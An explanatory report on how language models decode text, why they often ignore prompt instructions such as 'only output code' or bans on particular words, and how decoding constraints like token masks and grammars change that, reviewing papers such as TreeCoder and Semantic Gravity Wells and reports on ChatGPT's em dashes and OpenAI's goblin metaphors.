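# Instructions in the prompt and constraints during decoding: why language models ignore requests such as "only output valid code", and what enforcement changes

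## How a prompt and a decoding constraint act on a model's next word

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next in a text. Software uses those predictions to produce answers, summaries or code, one small piece at a time. Most developers control the model through the prompt, the text they give it as input, where they write instructions in ordinary language, such as "reply in French" or "only output valid Python code".

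*TreeCoder* (Princis, Sharma and David, 2026) describes requests like the Python one as "interpreted heuristically and often ignored", especially when they conflict with a bias the model has learned or must be followed over many steps. The paper gives this as the reason for its system, which applies rules, called decoding constraints, while the model generates text. An instruction is given at the start, as input, whereas a decoding constraint acts each time the software picks the next piece of text.

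### From scores to text

The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens are whole words, but words in other languages split into more tokens. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example of a German title by Einstein that has 12 words and 27 tokens.

Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In the textbook's example, the words "So long and thanks for" are followed by "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08.

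The model's computation ends with these probabilities. A separate step, decoding, chooses a token from them in one of several ways. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random, in proportion to the probabilities. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares sampling to throwing a dart at a line of length one, where each token covers a stretch as long as its probability. The software then adds the chosen token to the text and feeds the longer text back to the model, which computes new probabilities. After "all" is added to the sentence above, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. The loop ends when the software picks a special stop token or reaches a length limit.

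Several settings change the token probabilities before one token is sampled. Temperature raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so a low T favours the most probable token and a T near zero amounts to greedy decoding. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold, typically 0.9 to 0.95.

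Developers cannot always change these settings, so they may not be able to get greedy decoding, which is deterministic in theory. Anthropic rejects requests to Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 that set temperature, top-k or top-p to anything but the default, and its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list the same settings among those that can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message that allows only the default temperature of 1. For models that still accept the setting, Anthropic warns that even a temperature of zero does not make results fully deterministic.

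### What an instruction changes

An instruction enters this loop only as input text, and it works by changing the probabilities of what follows. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, after "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?" and "A:", a good model assigns "Charles" a high probability, because its training text contains many questions followed by their answers. Learning to predict text does not by itself make a model follow requests reliably, so developers add a stage called instruction tuning, in which the model trains on hundreds of thousands of questions, instructions and suitable responses. Many then train it on human judgements of its answers. This further training makes text that fits the instruction a more probable continuation.

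More probable is all it is. In plain decoding, no component compares the emerging text with the instruction.

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that adds two numbers, and the model has three options for its first token. "Here" would begin a sentence of explanation. A code fence, the three backticks that chat programs use to set off code, is formatting and not Python. The keyword "def" would begin the function.

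| First token | No instruction | "Only output Python code" | Same instruction, with only "def" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Here | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Code fence | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0 |
| def | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 |

The instruction multiplies the probability of "def" by five. Under greedy decoding, this changes the first token from "Here" to "def", so the first token never breaks the rule. Under sampling, "Here" and the fence still have a combined probability of 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.50, so half of all outputs break the rule at the first token. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would raise the probability of "def" to about 0.63, but more than a third of outputs would still break the rule. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 would change nothing, because "def" and the fence together reach only 0.85, so "Here" stays in the set.

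Greedy decoding looks safe in this table only because "def" has the highest probability. If the instruction had left the fence at 0.45 and "def" at 0.40, greedy decoding would have produced the fence on every run, while sampling would have produced "def" in about 40% of runs.

A rule about the whole output has to hold at every step, because a response that opens with "def" can still end with a paragraph of explanation. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a method for putting bounds on such risks, defines the chance that a response meets a requirement as the summed probability of all complete responses that satisfy it. The probability of each response is the product of its token probabilities. If each of 200 tokens carried an independent 1% chance of breaking a rule, only about 13% of outputs would follow it. Real risks are not spread so evenly, but the arithmetic gives one reason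 why the compliance rate, the share of outputs that meet a requirement, can be low even when the model follows the rule at nearly every step.

### What a mask changes

A decoding constraint limits which tokens the software may choose. The program that enforces it, the constrainer, works out at each step which tokens the rule allows and then applies a mask: it sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they again add up to one. In the notation of Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, slightly simplified, with p(v) for the old probability of a token v and p′(v) for the new one:

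p′(v) = p(v) / Z if v is allowed, and p′(v) = 0 if it is not,

where Z is the total old probability of all allowed tokens. In the example, a mask that allows only "def" makes Z equal to 0.50, and "def" gets 0.50 / 0.50 = 1. Without the instruction the sum would be 0.10 / 0.10, which is also 1. The mask fixes the first token whether or not anyone wrote the instruction, and whether the software then samples or chooses greedily. If the rule allowed the fence as well, Z would be 0.85 and the two tokens would get about 0.59 and 0.41, in the same proportion as before.

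*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) describes the same operation one step earlier, when the model has scores but not yet probabilities. The constrainer adds minus infinity to the score of each forbidden token, so softmax gives that token a probability of zero. Repeating this over a whole output can make the relative odds of the permitted outputs differ from the model's own.

A mask removes every token the rule forbids, however probable, whereas top-k and top-p sampling remove only improbable ones. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Decode-Time Grammars*. They asked a strong model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for code in TileLang, a little-used language for programming graphics chips. The model repeatedly wrote "T.Buffer", a spelling from a neighbouring language, instead of TileLang's "T.Tensor". They argue that an instruction to use one and avoid the other can lower the error rate,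 but that it has to outweigh the model's tendency to write the wrong spelling and leaves that spelling available. A mask removes the spelling just as easily whether its probability is 0.01 or 0.99.

Most rules concern more than one token, so the constrainer must check unfinished text. The test usually comes from a grammar, a formal definition of which strings belong to a language or format, or from a schema, which lists the fields and types a data record must have. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) gives the usual condition, which is that a token is allowed if the text so far plus that token can still be extended into a complete string of the language. The stop token is allowed only when the text is complete. For example, "def add(a, b" is not yet valid Python, but it can be extended into valid Python. A closing bracket or a comma may come next, but a semicolon or the stop token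 may not.

A mask based on the full Python grammar would do little to prevent the chatty opening in the example. "Here" is a legal variable name, and "Here is the" is a legal expression that tests whether two variables refer to the same object. The mask would not block anything until the word "function", and by then the model would have to continue from an odd first line. Python also permits comments almost anywhere, and a comment can contain prose. The invented mask avoids both problems by allowing only "def" at the start, but this excludes every program that starts with an import.

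Developers used to be able to constrain the output more crudely by writing the first word of the answer themselves, such as "def", and letting the model continue. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* advises them to put instructions in the system prompt instead, because prefilling an answer this way now returns an error on these models. Enforced schemas are still available.

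A mask gives a narrow guarantee, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a property of the decoding procedure: any output that reaches its end obeys the grammar, provided the constrainer implements the grammar exactly. The output may not reach its end, since a length limit can cut a function off halfway. A badly matched rule can also leave no allowed token with any probability. Z is then zero, the formula is undefined, and generation cannot continue from that point. Princis and colleagues' system marks such a branch as dead, and some of its search methods go back and try another.

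### Four reasons for a miss

When an output breaks an instruction, the model may have been able to comply but didn't, or it may have been unable to do what the developer asked. The request may also have been ambiguous or have conflicted with another instruction. The output often looks the same in all four cases, but the remedies differ.

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, designed a test to separate ability from compliance. They gave five Qwen3.5 models the same multiple-choice questions under two instructions, one asking for the correct option and the other for an incorrect one. For the questions each model answered correctly under the first instruction, they counted how often it still gave the correct answer under the second. On a set of school reading questions with four options, the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters (the trained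 numbers inside a model), did so 95.72% of the time. The largest, with 27 billion, did so 4.15% of the time.

Blind guessing would pick the correct option only a quarter of the time, so the small model's failure comes from a default, which is what a model does without an instruction on the matter, rather than from a lack of knowledge. However, the test does not rule out that the small model is unable to process a reversed request at all, which would be a different problem from lacking knowledge.

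In the arithmetic part of the same study, where the reversed line asked for twice the answer, some failures came from plain inability. The smallest model solved 8.70% of the problems in one set, so it mostly had no right answer to double. The largest solved 97.04%, but among the problems it could solve, it returned the undoubled answer more often than the 9-billion model did. Greater size had overcome the inability without fully removing the default. When a model can't solve a problem, a mask can only make its wrong answer well-formed.

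The instruction "Only output Python code" is ambiguous. It doesn't specify whether comments count as code, whether a code fence is acceptable, or whether the user wants a single function or a whole script. A person who writes a constraint has to decide these questions, and may decide them badly. For example, Princis and colleagues include a rule against explanations that requires the output to start with "def" and to contain no capital letters after the first line. The rule catches most English prose, but read literally, it also rejects any function with "return True" on its second line, because Python capitalizes "True".

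Conflicts between instructions are easiest to see when the instructions call for different languages. In one test in *Who is In Charge?* (2025), the system prompt (the text a developer places ahead of the user's messages) required English only, and the user asked for a blog post in French only. The model wrote a long passage in French and then drifted into English, which satisfied neither instruction. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) reports that when instructions conflicted, six models produced exactly the response the system prompt called for between 9.7% and 55.0% of the time. The paper also sorts the failures of nine models by stage. For eight of them, more failures occurred while producing the response than while identifying the instructions or while resolving the conflict between them. A model can therefore settle on the right instruction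 and still fail to carry it out, so conflict and inability evidently overlap as causes of failure.

### Valid and correct

An output is valid if it meets the formal rule, for example if it parses as Python, and correct if it does what the user wanted. A function named "add" that returns a − b is valid but incorrect. A working function inside a code fence is invalid under the rule in the example, although a user could copy it out and run it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore report both the parse rate (the share of outputs that a program can read in the required format) and the accuracy (the share with the right answer) for each method they test.

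Farajidizaji and Raina's multiple-choice test shows that an answer can satisfy a decoding constraint and still violate the prompt. They compared only the scores of the letters A to D and took the highest, which has the same effect as masking every other token. Every answer was therefore a valid letter, but 95.72% of them went against the instruction.

Validity also depends on which rule the constrainer enforces. Zhang and colleagues had a very small model write database queries without restricting the column names. All 90 queries were well-formed, but each named a column that did not exist. A constrainer given the database's column names can allow only those, so that every query uses real columns, though the model may still pick the wrong one.

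A mask can enforce a requirement only if a program can check it on unfinished text. Syntax can be checked this way, and so can membership in a known list, such as the columns of a database. Princis and colleagues' syntax rule drops the unfinished last line and tests whether the rest compiles. They also have a rule for unit tests, which are small programs that run the code and compare its results with the expected ones. This rule has to accept every partial program and can reject only a finished one, so it cannot steer the choice of the next token.

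Tone and truth are harder still, because nobody has formally defined which strings are polite or true. Wadhwa and colleagues make the same point about harmfulness, and add that code security is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can determine for every piece of code whether it is secure. Evaluators therefore substitute a test that a program can run, such as matching against a list of phrases or applying a trained classifier, and any guarantee covers only that test.

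## Small code models told to output only code

Princis and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on TreeCoder, their constraint system, in November 2025 and published the final version in June 2026 at PLDI, a programming languages conference. Their claim that models often ignore instructions such as "only output valid Python code" rests on two sets of experiments with small open models. In one, they counted how often CodeLlama-7B, a 7-billion-parameter code model from August 2023, broke requirements that appeared only in its prompt. In the other, they used decoding constraints to block the commentary that some models kept putting around their code.

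Both sets use MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a collection of short Python exercises with unit tests. The researchers put some of the tests (the public tests) in the prompt and held back the rest. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test.

### Requirements that CodeLlama-7B broke

For each problem, the software drew five programs without constraints and kept the highest-scoring one. Princis and colleagues then measured what share of these programs each of seven checks would have rejected. The percentages below are theirs, but the reasons are this report's judgement, based on what each check measures.

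| Requirement | Programs that broke it | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the unit tests | 55.6% | Mostly inability |
| Run without an error | 39.6% | Mostly inability |
| Correct types and syntax | 25.9% | Inability, perhaps some missing type annotations |
| No explanations | 12.9% | Default |
| No comments | 4.1% | Default |
| Valid syntax | 2.4% | Inability or stray text |
| Right function name and number of arguments | 1.9% | Unclear |

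Princis and colleagues conclude that the model ignores many instructions, but the largest figures are poor evidence for this. Passing the tests requires a correct solution, and a model that can't find one will fail however the request is worded. The same is largely true of runtime errors such as infinite loops. The checks also overlap, because a program that doesn't compile can't run or pass a test either, so one bad program can appear in four rows of the table.

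Leaving out explanations and comments takes no programming skill, so the failure rates for those two rules, 12.9% and 4.1%, come closest to measuring how often the models ignored an instruction. The 12.9% is probably too high. English sentences rarely compile, yet only 2.4% of programs failed the syntax check. Even if no program had both a syntax error and a comment, the two groups together would make up only 6.5% of programs. At least 6.4% of programs therefore failed the check for explanations although they contained no comments and passed the syntax check. Some may have ended in a one-line remark, because the syntax check skips the last line. Others were probably ordinary Python, since the check for explanations also rejects any program that starts with an import or has a capital letter after its first line.

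CodeLlama-7B also used the right function name and number of arguments in 98.1% of cases. Princis and colleagues count it among the models that generally followed instructions to write only code. The claim that models often ignore such instructions therefore depends mainly on the second set of experiments.

### Explanation, code, explanation

Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-7B and DeepSeek-R1-7B tended to write explanations before and after the code, even when the prompt asked for code only. DeepSeek-R1-7B is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers, so some of its opening text may have been reasoning rather than commentary. Python can't run these replies as written, and without decoding constraints the models solved almost no problems.

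Random sampling can't explain the pattern in Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, because the software ran these models with beam search, which keeps the most probable partial texts at each step (five in this case) instead of drawing at random. The models added commentary by default, and the instruction didn't change the probabilities enough to prevent this.

The researchers enforced their rule against explanations by constraining the output. It must start with "def", which prevents an introduction, and it can't contain capital letters after the first line, which stops most closing remarks at their first letter.

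| Model | Problems solved, no constraint | Problems solved, no-explanations rule enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | near zero | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B | near zero | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | near zero | 54.6% |

These figures are shares of problems solved, not compliance rates. Any program that passes the check obeys the rule, so all of Mistral-7B's finished programs should have complied, even though it solved only a third of the problems. Princis and colleagues mix up the two measures when they describe a change from "near-zero compliance" to reliable code generation in a given share of cases.

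The figures for DeepSeek-7B also differ between versions of the paper by Princis and colleagues. The published version gives 40.0% with the no-explanations rule and 42.0% with a syntax check alone. An earlier draft gives 61.8% with the rule and shows no gain from the syntax check alone. Mistral-7B's result is the same in both versions, so it is the better one to rely on.

All of these models are small, and most were already old when the paper appeared, so their behaviour is weak evidence about the frontier models that now work as coding agents.

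### Why a syntax check came too late

A syntax check did nothing to keep commentary out of Mistral-7B's output. The check skips the unfinished last line, so it doesn't cover the first line until the model starts a second one. By then the model may have written "Here is a Python function that solves the problem:", which no later text can turn into valid Python.

Beam search does not go back to an earlier point. It could switch to another of its five texts, but if the model strongly favours an introduction, all five probably begin with one. The search can then avoid rejection only by never starting a second line. In the draft's figures, the search for Mistral-7B took 603 expansions (computations of next-token probabilities) with the syntax check and 205 without it. First lines that never end would produce such an increase, although Princis and colleagues say only that the check usually triggers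 after the explanation has begun, when recovery is difficult.

A check that catches an error late can still help if the search can go back. Princis and colleagues tested a search for the programming language Rust that returns to the last valid line after an error. Rust's checker gives little detail on unfinished functions, so their software first closes any open brackets and adds a placeholder for the missing part. The share of CodeLlama-7B's programs that compiled rose from 63.8% to 88.3%, while the average time per problem rose from 4.7 to 21.4 seconds. A program that compiles can still be wrong, so these figures don't show how many more programs were correct. CodeLlama-7B was also less prone to commentary than Mistral-7B, so the result doesn't prove that backtracking would have fixed Mistral-7B's output.

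### Why "def" needed help

TreeCoder checks only a shortlist of candidate tokens at each step, because checking all of the tens of thousands of possible next tokens would be too slow. In beam search, the shortlist is the most probable tokens, normally five. It can therefore leave out "def", which a mask over the whole vocabulary would allow however improbable it was.

The models that tended to add commentary often gave "def" a low probability as the first token. If "def" was not on the shortlist, every candidate would break the rule and the search would end at its first step. Princis and colleagues therefore lengthened the list to 25 tokens and added "def" to it by hand.

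At the first token, this has almost the same effect as prefilling the answer with "def". The published comparisons don't include a run with a prefilled "def" and no other constraint, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the first word and how much from the ban on capitals.

### A rule that bans ordinary Python

According to the printed pseudocode, the ban on capitals rules out True, False, None, standard error names such as ValueError, and any quoted text that contains a capital. A function could not print "Yes", for example. Some MBPP exercises require function names with capitals, such as "is_Even", and those functions could not call themselves.

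A model can sometimes avoid the banned words. For example, to test whether a number is even, it can return the result of a comparison instead of writing True and False on separate lines. But the ban rules out any correct program that needs one of those words, so the accuracy figures may understate what a better rule would achieve. The ban can also miss an explanation written without capitals.

The software may be more lenient than the pseudocode, which is not an exact record of the program. For instance, the pseudocode for the unit-test check stores its result as "pass" but then reads a variable called "valid". Princis and colleagues don't mention any exceptions for words like True.

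### Where the gain from unit tests comes from

Enforcing unit tests helped CodeLlama-7B more than any other single constraint, and this gain has little to do with commentary. With sampling, the model solved 32.3% of problems without constraints and 60.0% with unit tests enforced. Checks on form helped much less. Accuracy was 32.8% with comments banned, 34.0% with valid syntax required, and 36.1% with the right function name and arguments required. Accuracy rose to 47.1% with a check that the program runs and to 47.5% with a check of types and syntax.

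Unit tests can reject only finished programs, so they improve plain sampling by selecting among its outputs. When the model wrote five programs for each problem without any constraint, at least one was correct for 62.0% of problems. The correct programs were mostly among these samples already, and the public tests helped the software pick them out.

Princis and colleagues compared TreeCoder with a simple loop that generates a complete answer, checks it and tries again until the checks pass. The loop did nearly as well, solving 57.6% of problems against 60.7% for TreeCoder's sampling with the same checks. It needed about half as many expansions (162 against 316) but took 5.7 seconds per problem against 3.2. Most of the accuracy therefore came from using the tests to reject answers, and TreeCoder's main advantage over the loop was speed.

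More elaborate searches record which branches led to failed programs and avoid them later. With syntax, comments and unit tests all checked, Monte Carlo tree search reached 65.3% and ASAp, another such method, reached 68.9%, each with more than 1,000 expansions. When Princis and colleagues tuned each method under a soft limit of ten seconds per problem, sampling with unit tests overtook both, reaching 58.4% on the test problems, compared with 45.4% for Monte Carlo tree search and 49.9% for ASAp.

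Selection also helps on harder tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, selection with unit tests raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's accuracy from 22.8% to 32.2% and roughly doubled the running time. The gain is useful to a developer who has tests, but it doesn't show that the model had ignored an instruction.

### Extracting the code afterwards

When a model surrounds a working function with commentary, a program can often extract the function, and evaluators routinely do this. *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026), a study of open code models, extracted the code block from each reply before submitting the code to the programming site LeetCode. *Evaluation of LLMs on Syntax-Aware Code Fill-in-the-Middle Tasks* (2024) applied such processing to chat models including GPT-4, and calls it vital and often underestimated.

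Princis and colleagues report no run for Mistral-7B or DeepSeek-7B that extracts the code from the unconstrained replies. The near-zero scores may therefore partly reflect how strictly the replies were read. Other studies give some idea of what extraction could have recovered.

In *Exploring the Impact of the Output Format* (2024), Macedo, Tian and colleagues had eleven open models translate programs between five languages. When one prompt told the models to respond with code only, an estimated 59.3% of the replies still contained additional text. The software always chose the most probable token, so random sampling did not cause these failures.

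A second prompt without that instruction produced additional text in only 32.7% of replies. It ended with a label such as "Python Code:", which code naturally follows, while the first prompt was written as a chat request. The lower rate therefore doesn't mean that the instruction made things worse, but evidently the wording around an instruction can matter more than the instruction itself.

When Macedo and colleagues ran the code-only replies unedited, an average of 4.92% of translations were correct. The average rose to 31.92% when they changed the prompt to ask for the code between code fences, supplied the opening fence themselves, and extracted the text before the closing one. For CodeLlama-7B, the model in the first TreeCoder experiment, the share rose from 18.30% to 33.27%.

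Extraction can fail too, because it also relies on the model to keep to a format. When the prompt didn't ask for a fence, CodeLlama-7B seldom used one, so the extraction pattern matched only 6.6% of its replies. Its score fell to 1.83%, far below its score without extraction. Mixtral, a larger model, started a new fence instead of continuing the one the prompt had opened, so the pattern captured the wrong text and the score fell from 35.60% to zero.

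*CodeTransBenchmark* (Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues, 2026) describes a more tolerant extractor. It adds points to each line for signs of code, such as brackets and programming keywords, and subtracts them for bullets and typical opening phrases. It also repairs missing fences. The test used replies from eight open models asked to put translated code in a fenced block. The table shows the share of correct translations under three ways of reading the same replies.

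| Model | Remove only the fences | Expect an exact format | Tolerant extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral | 23.68% | 53.57% | 56.29% |
| Llama 3 | 11.25% | 0.00% | 17.91% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.13% | 0.16% | 8.51% |

More than half of Codestral's correct translations came with natural-language text, so a parser that only removed the code fences rejected working code. More tolerant extraction helped Mistral-7B much less. 69.11% of its translations still failed to compile, probably because the model couldn't translate the code correctly rather than because of stray commentary. Kowalczuk and colleagues published in September 2026, but the models they tested date from 2023 and 2024, so the study doesn't show that newer small models still behave this way.

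Extracting the code would probably have repaired many of the TreeCoder failures. With commentary blocked, the three models solved between a third and just over half of the problems, so they could write many of the functions, and MBPP functions are short. Mistral-7B's poor result in translation is weak evidence against this, because that study included Go and Rust, where the small models it tested did especially badly.

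Some failures would have remained even with an extractor. TreeCoder stops an answer at 256 tokens, so a long introduction may reach that limit before the function is complete. The risk is greatest for DeepSeek-R1-7B, which may use many tokens on reasoning. Running an extractor on the original replies would show how much the constraint added.

### What extraction cannot recover

In *ChopChop*, Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2026, first posted September 2025) saw the same stray commentary in a different task. They asked three small code models to rewrite ten short programs in a toy language without changing what the programs compute. The prompt banned comments and explanations and included the instruction "ONLY output code, then IMMEDIATELY stop," but the models still often added explanations and formatting.

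Each model tried the ten programs at five temperatures, for a total of 50 attempts. The researchers ran every attempt with no constraint, with the toy language's grammar enforced, and with a stricter constraint that allowed only programs equivalent to the original under a list of rewriting rules. They also tested a second prompt that asked for code fences around the answer, so that commentary alone would not count as a failure.

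| Successes out of 50 | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | CodeLlama-7B | CodeLlama-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fences, no constraint | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No fences, grammar | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No fences, equivalence | 33 | 43 | 42 |
| Fences, no constraint | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Fences, grammar | 1 | 23 | 15 |
| Fences, equivalence | 45 | 41 | 38 |

For the two CodeLlama models, asking for fences raised the number of successes from 0 to 13. Some good answers had therefore failed only because of commentary, but about three quarters of attempts still failed when commentary no longer counted against them. These failures include programs that did not compute the same thing as the original.

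Without fences, the grammar constraint did not keep commentary out. In the toy language, a row of names separated by spaces is a function call, so English can pass as code. The constraint accepted a line from CodeLlama-7B that began "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program". The equivalence constraint blocks such lines because a program made of undefined names can't be equivalent to the original.

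DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B is the clearest case of a failure that extraction can't repair. It frequently wrote Python, Lisp or TypeScript instead of the toy language, so its reply often contained no valid answer to extract. With the equivalence constraint, it succeeded in 33 attempts without fences and 45 with them. Nagy and colleagues wrote the ten tasks themselves, and an invented language makes failure more likely than Python would. The constraint also needed the original program as a reference, which exists when a user asks for a rewrite but not when they ask for a new function.

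## Words and punctuation a model keeps using after being told not to

A ban on a single word is a simpler test than a request for bare code, because the model needs no programming skill to comply and a program can check the answer by searching for the word. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) used such bans to measure how compliance depends on the word's probability without the ban.

### Banning the obvious answer

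Rana collected 2,500 short prompts that each call for one obvious word, such as "Spill the ___" (beans) or "The capital of France is ___" (Paris). Rana kept a prompt only if another language model gave the intended word without having seen it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, was then told to reply with exactly one word and not to use the obvious one. It answered each prompt 16 times.

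P0 is the probability that the model answers with the word when the prompt contains no ban:

P0 = Σ P(v) × P(end | v)

Here v runs over the spellings of the word, with and without capitals or a leading space. P(v) is the product of the spelling's token probabilities, and P(end | v) is the probability that the word ends there, so "Parisian" does not count as "Paris".

| P0 | Prompts | Answers that used the banned word |
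|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% |

Rana fitted a curve to all the answers. It gives the chance of a violation as 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 × P0)), where P0 is roughly the share of answers that would contain the word without the ban. The ban reduces that share from roughly 10% to about 6% when P0 is 0.1, and from roughly 90% to about 39% when P0 is 0.9. The instruction therefore helps in both cases, but it leaves many more violations when the word was already likely to appear.

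The curve closely fits the averages of the five groups, but it predicts single prompts much less accurately, because prompts with the same P0 differ widely in how often the model breaks the ban.

### What happens inside the model

Rana then looked for the point in the model's computation where answers that follow the ban begin to differ from answers that break it. For this analysis, Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's most probable answer under the ban contained the banned word, and as a success otherwise. There were 624 failures and 1,876 successes.

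The ban reduced the word's probability much less in failures than in successes. Among prompts with a P0 of at least 0.8, it lowered the probability by an average of 0.90 in successes but only 0.19 in failures. Among prompts with a P0 below 0.2, it raised the probability by 0.41 in failures. Part of this gap comes from sorting the prompts into successes and failures, since a word can be the top answer only if its probability is still high. The sorting also largely explains the rise at low P0, although Rana argues that it does not. A word that starts below 0.2 will rarely become the most probable answer unless something raises its probability.

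Banning a word raised its probability in 27.2% of failures and 12.8% of successes, or about one prompt in six overall. Naming a word can therefore make it more likely, as users sometimes suspect, but this explains only a minority of failures. In another 39.9% of failures, the ban lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1, but not enough to prevent the word from appearing. In the remaining failures, the probability hardly changed.

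Qwen2.5-7B computes its next-token scores in 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, and each layer adds to the result of the one before. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, such as those of the instruction, and a feed-forward network then processes the result at the current position. Rana applied the model's final scoring step to the state after each layer, which gives the token the model would choose if it stopped there.

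The banned word's probability stayed near zero up to layer 21 in all cases, then diverged between failures and successes in layers 22 to 27. For prompts with a P0 of at least 0.8, the word's final probability without the ban was nearly the same in both groups, at 0.94 in failures and 0.93 in successes. With the ban, it was 0.86 in failures and 0.22 in successes, where it rose until about layer 25 and then fell.

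Both parts of the last layer contributed to the difference. With the ban in place, the feed-forward network added 12.4 points to the word's score in failures and 9.7 in successes. Attention subtracted 0.8 points in failures and 1.2 in successes. If all other scores stayed the same, the feed-forward difference alone would multiply the word's odds by about 16.

These measurements are correlations, so Rana also intervened in the computation with a method called activation patching. The software runs a prompt without the ban and saves the model's internal state at the position where the answer begins. It then runs the prompt with the ban, replaces the state after one layer with the saved one, and runs the remaining layers. If the word's probability changes, the replaced state carried some of the ban's effect.

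Replacing the state after any of layers 0 to 17 changed almost nothing. When the model had obeyed the ban, replacing the state after layer 26 raised the banned word's probability by 0.24, and after layer 27 by 0.38. The layer 27 result is true by construction, because no layer follows it and the swap restores the answer without the ban. The layer 25 result is more informative. The swap there raised the probability by no more than 0.07, so the two later layers must have suppressed most of the increase by attending to the instruction at earlier positions.

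In failures, the swap lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15, which suggests that the ban had raised it. But this average depends on the sample, because Rana drew equal numbers of failures from the five P0 groups. The highest group contains 70% of all failures, and in that group the ban lowered the probability on average.

Paying more attention to the banned word than to "Do not" can't explain why the model fails, because it does this at least as often when it succeeds. Rana found the pattern in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes. The first version of the paper, posted in January 2026, had not measured such patterns among successes. Rana has since corrected this and several other errors and rerun all the experiments.

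The study tested one fairly small model on one-word answers. Many of the prompts also contain conflicting instructions. For example, banning "Paris" leaves no correct one-word answer to a question about the capital of France. Some violations may therefore result from putting the correct answer ahead of the ban, rather than from failed attempts to obey it. Rana recommends describing a forbidden category instead of naming the word, as in "Do not mention any cities", but did not test this.

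### Em dashes in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's habit of using em dashes affects many users but has hardly been measured. Users can write standing requests in ChatGPT's custom instructions, but Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen if you tell it not to use em dashes* reports that ChatGPT used to ignore requests to avoid the dash. In *Please make it stop using em dashes!*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user calls the results "totally unreliable". Another had more success by permitting dashes in one part of the reply, but sometimes had to repeat the request, which may have had as much to do with the length of the conversation as with the dash.

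On 14 November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT now followed custom instructions not to use em dashes. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters* reproduces his post. OpenAI itself said only that ChatGPT was "now better at not using em dashes" if users asked for this in their custom instructions, as quoted in heise online's *Sam Altman*. ChatGPT's default behavior did not change. According to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT achieves a new level of intelligence not using the em dash*, some users replied to Altman with examples of dashes that ChatGPT had produced despite the instruction.

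None of these reports gives a compliance rate or explains what OpenAI changed. Gizmodo guesses that the company found a way to give custom instructions more weight. It is also unclear why the model uses em dashes so often. Engadget suggests that they may be common in the training text and that nobody taught the model to avoid them.

Punctuation is hard to ban by instruction because a reply has many places where it could appear, and even a small chance of a dash at each one adds up.

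### Goblins in OpenAI's models

The origin of another habit is much better documented. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

The company found the cause after GPT-5.4, when the increase had grown. "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose at the time, had a system prompt that asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as frequent per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

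The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI had also trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and the model becomes more likely to produce high-scoring ones. The scoring included a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. When OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks, this reward gave higher scores to those with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it examined.

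OpenAI had applied the reward only to answers with the Nerdy prompt, but as mentions of the creatures increased in those answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the prompt. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward made the words more frequent, some of the model's answers became examples for later training, and those examples made the words more frequent still. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

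OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. That model never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI relied on an instruction instead for Codex, its coding agent.

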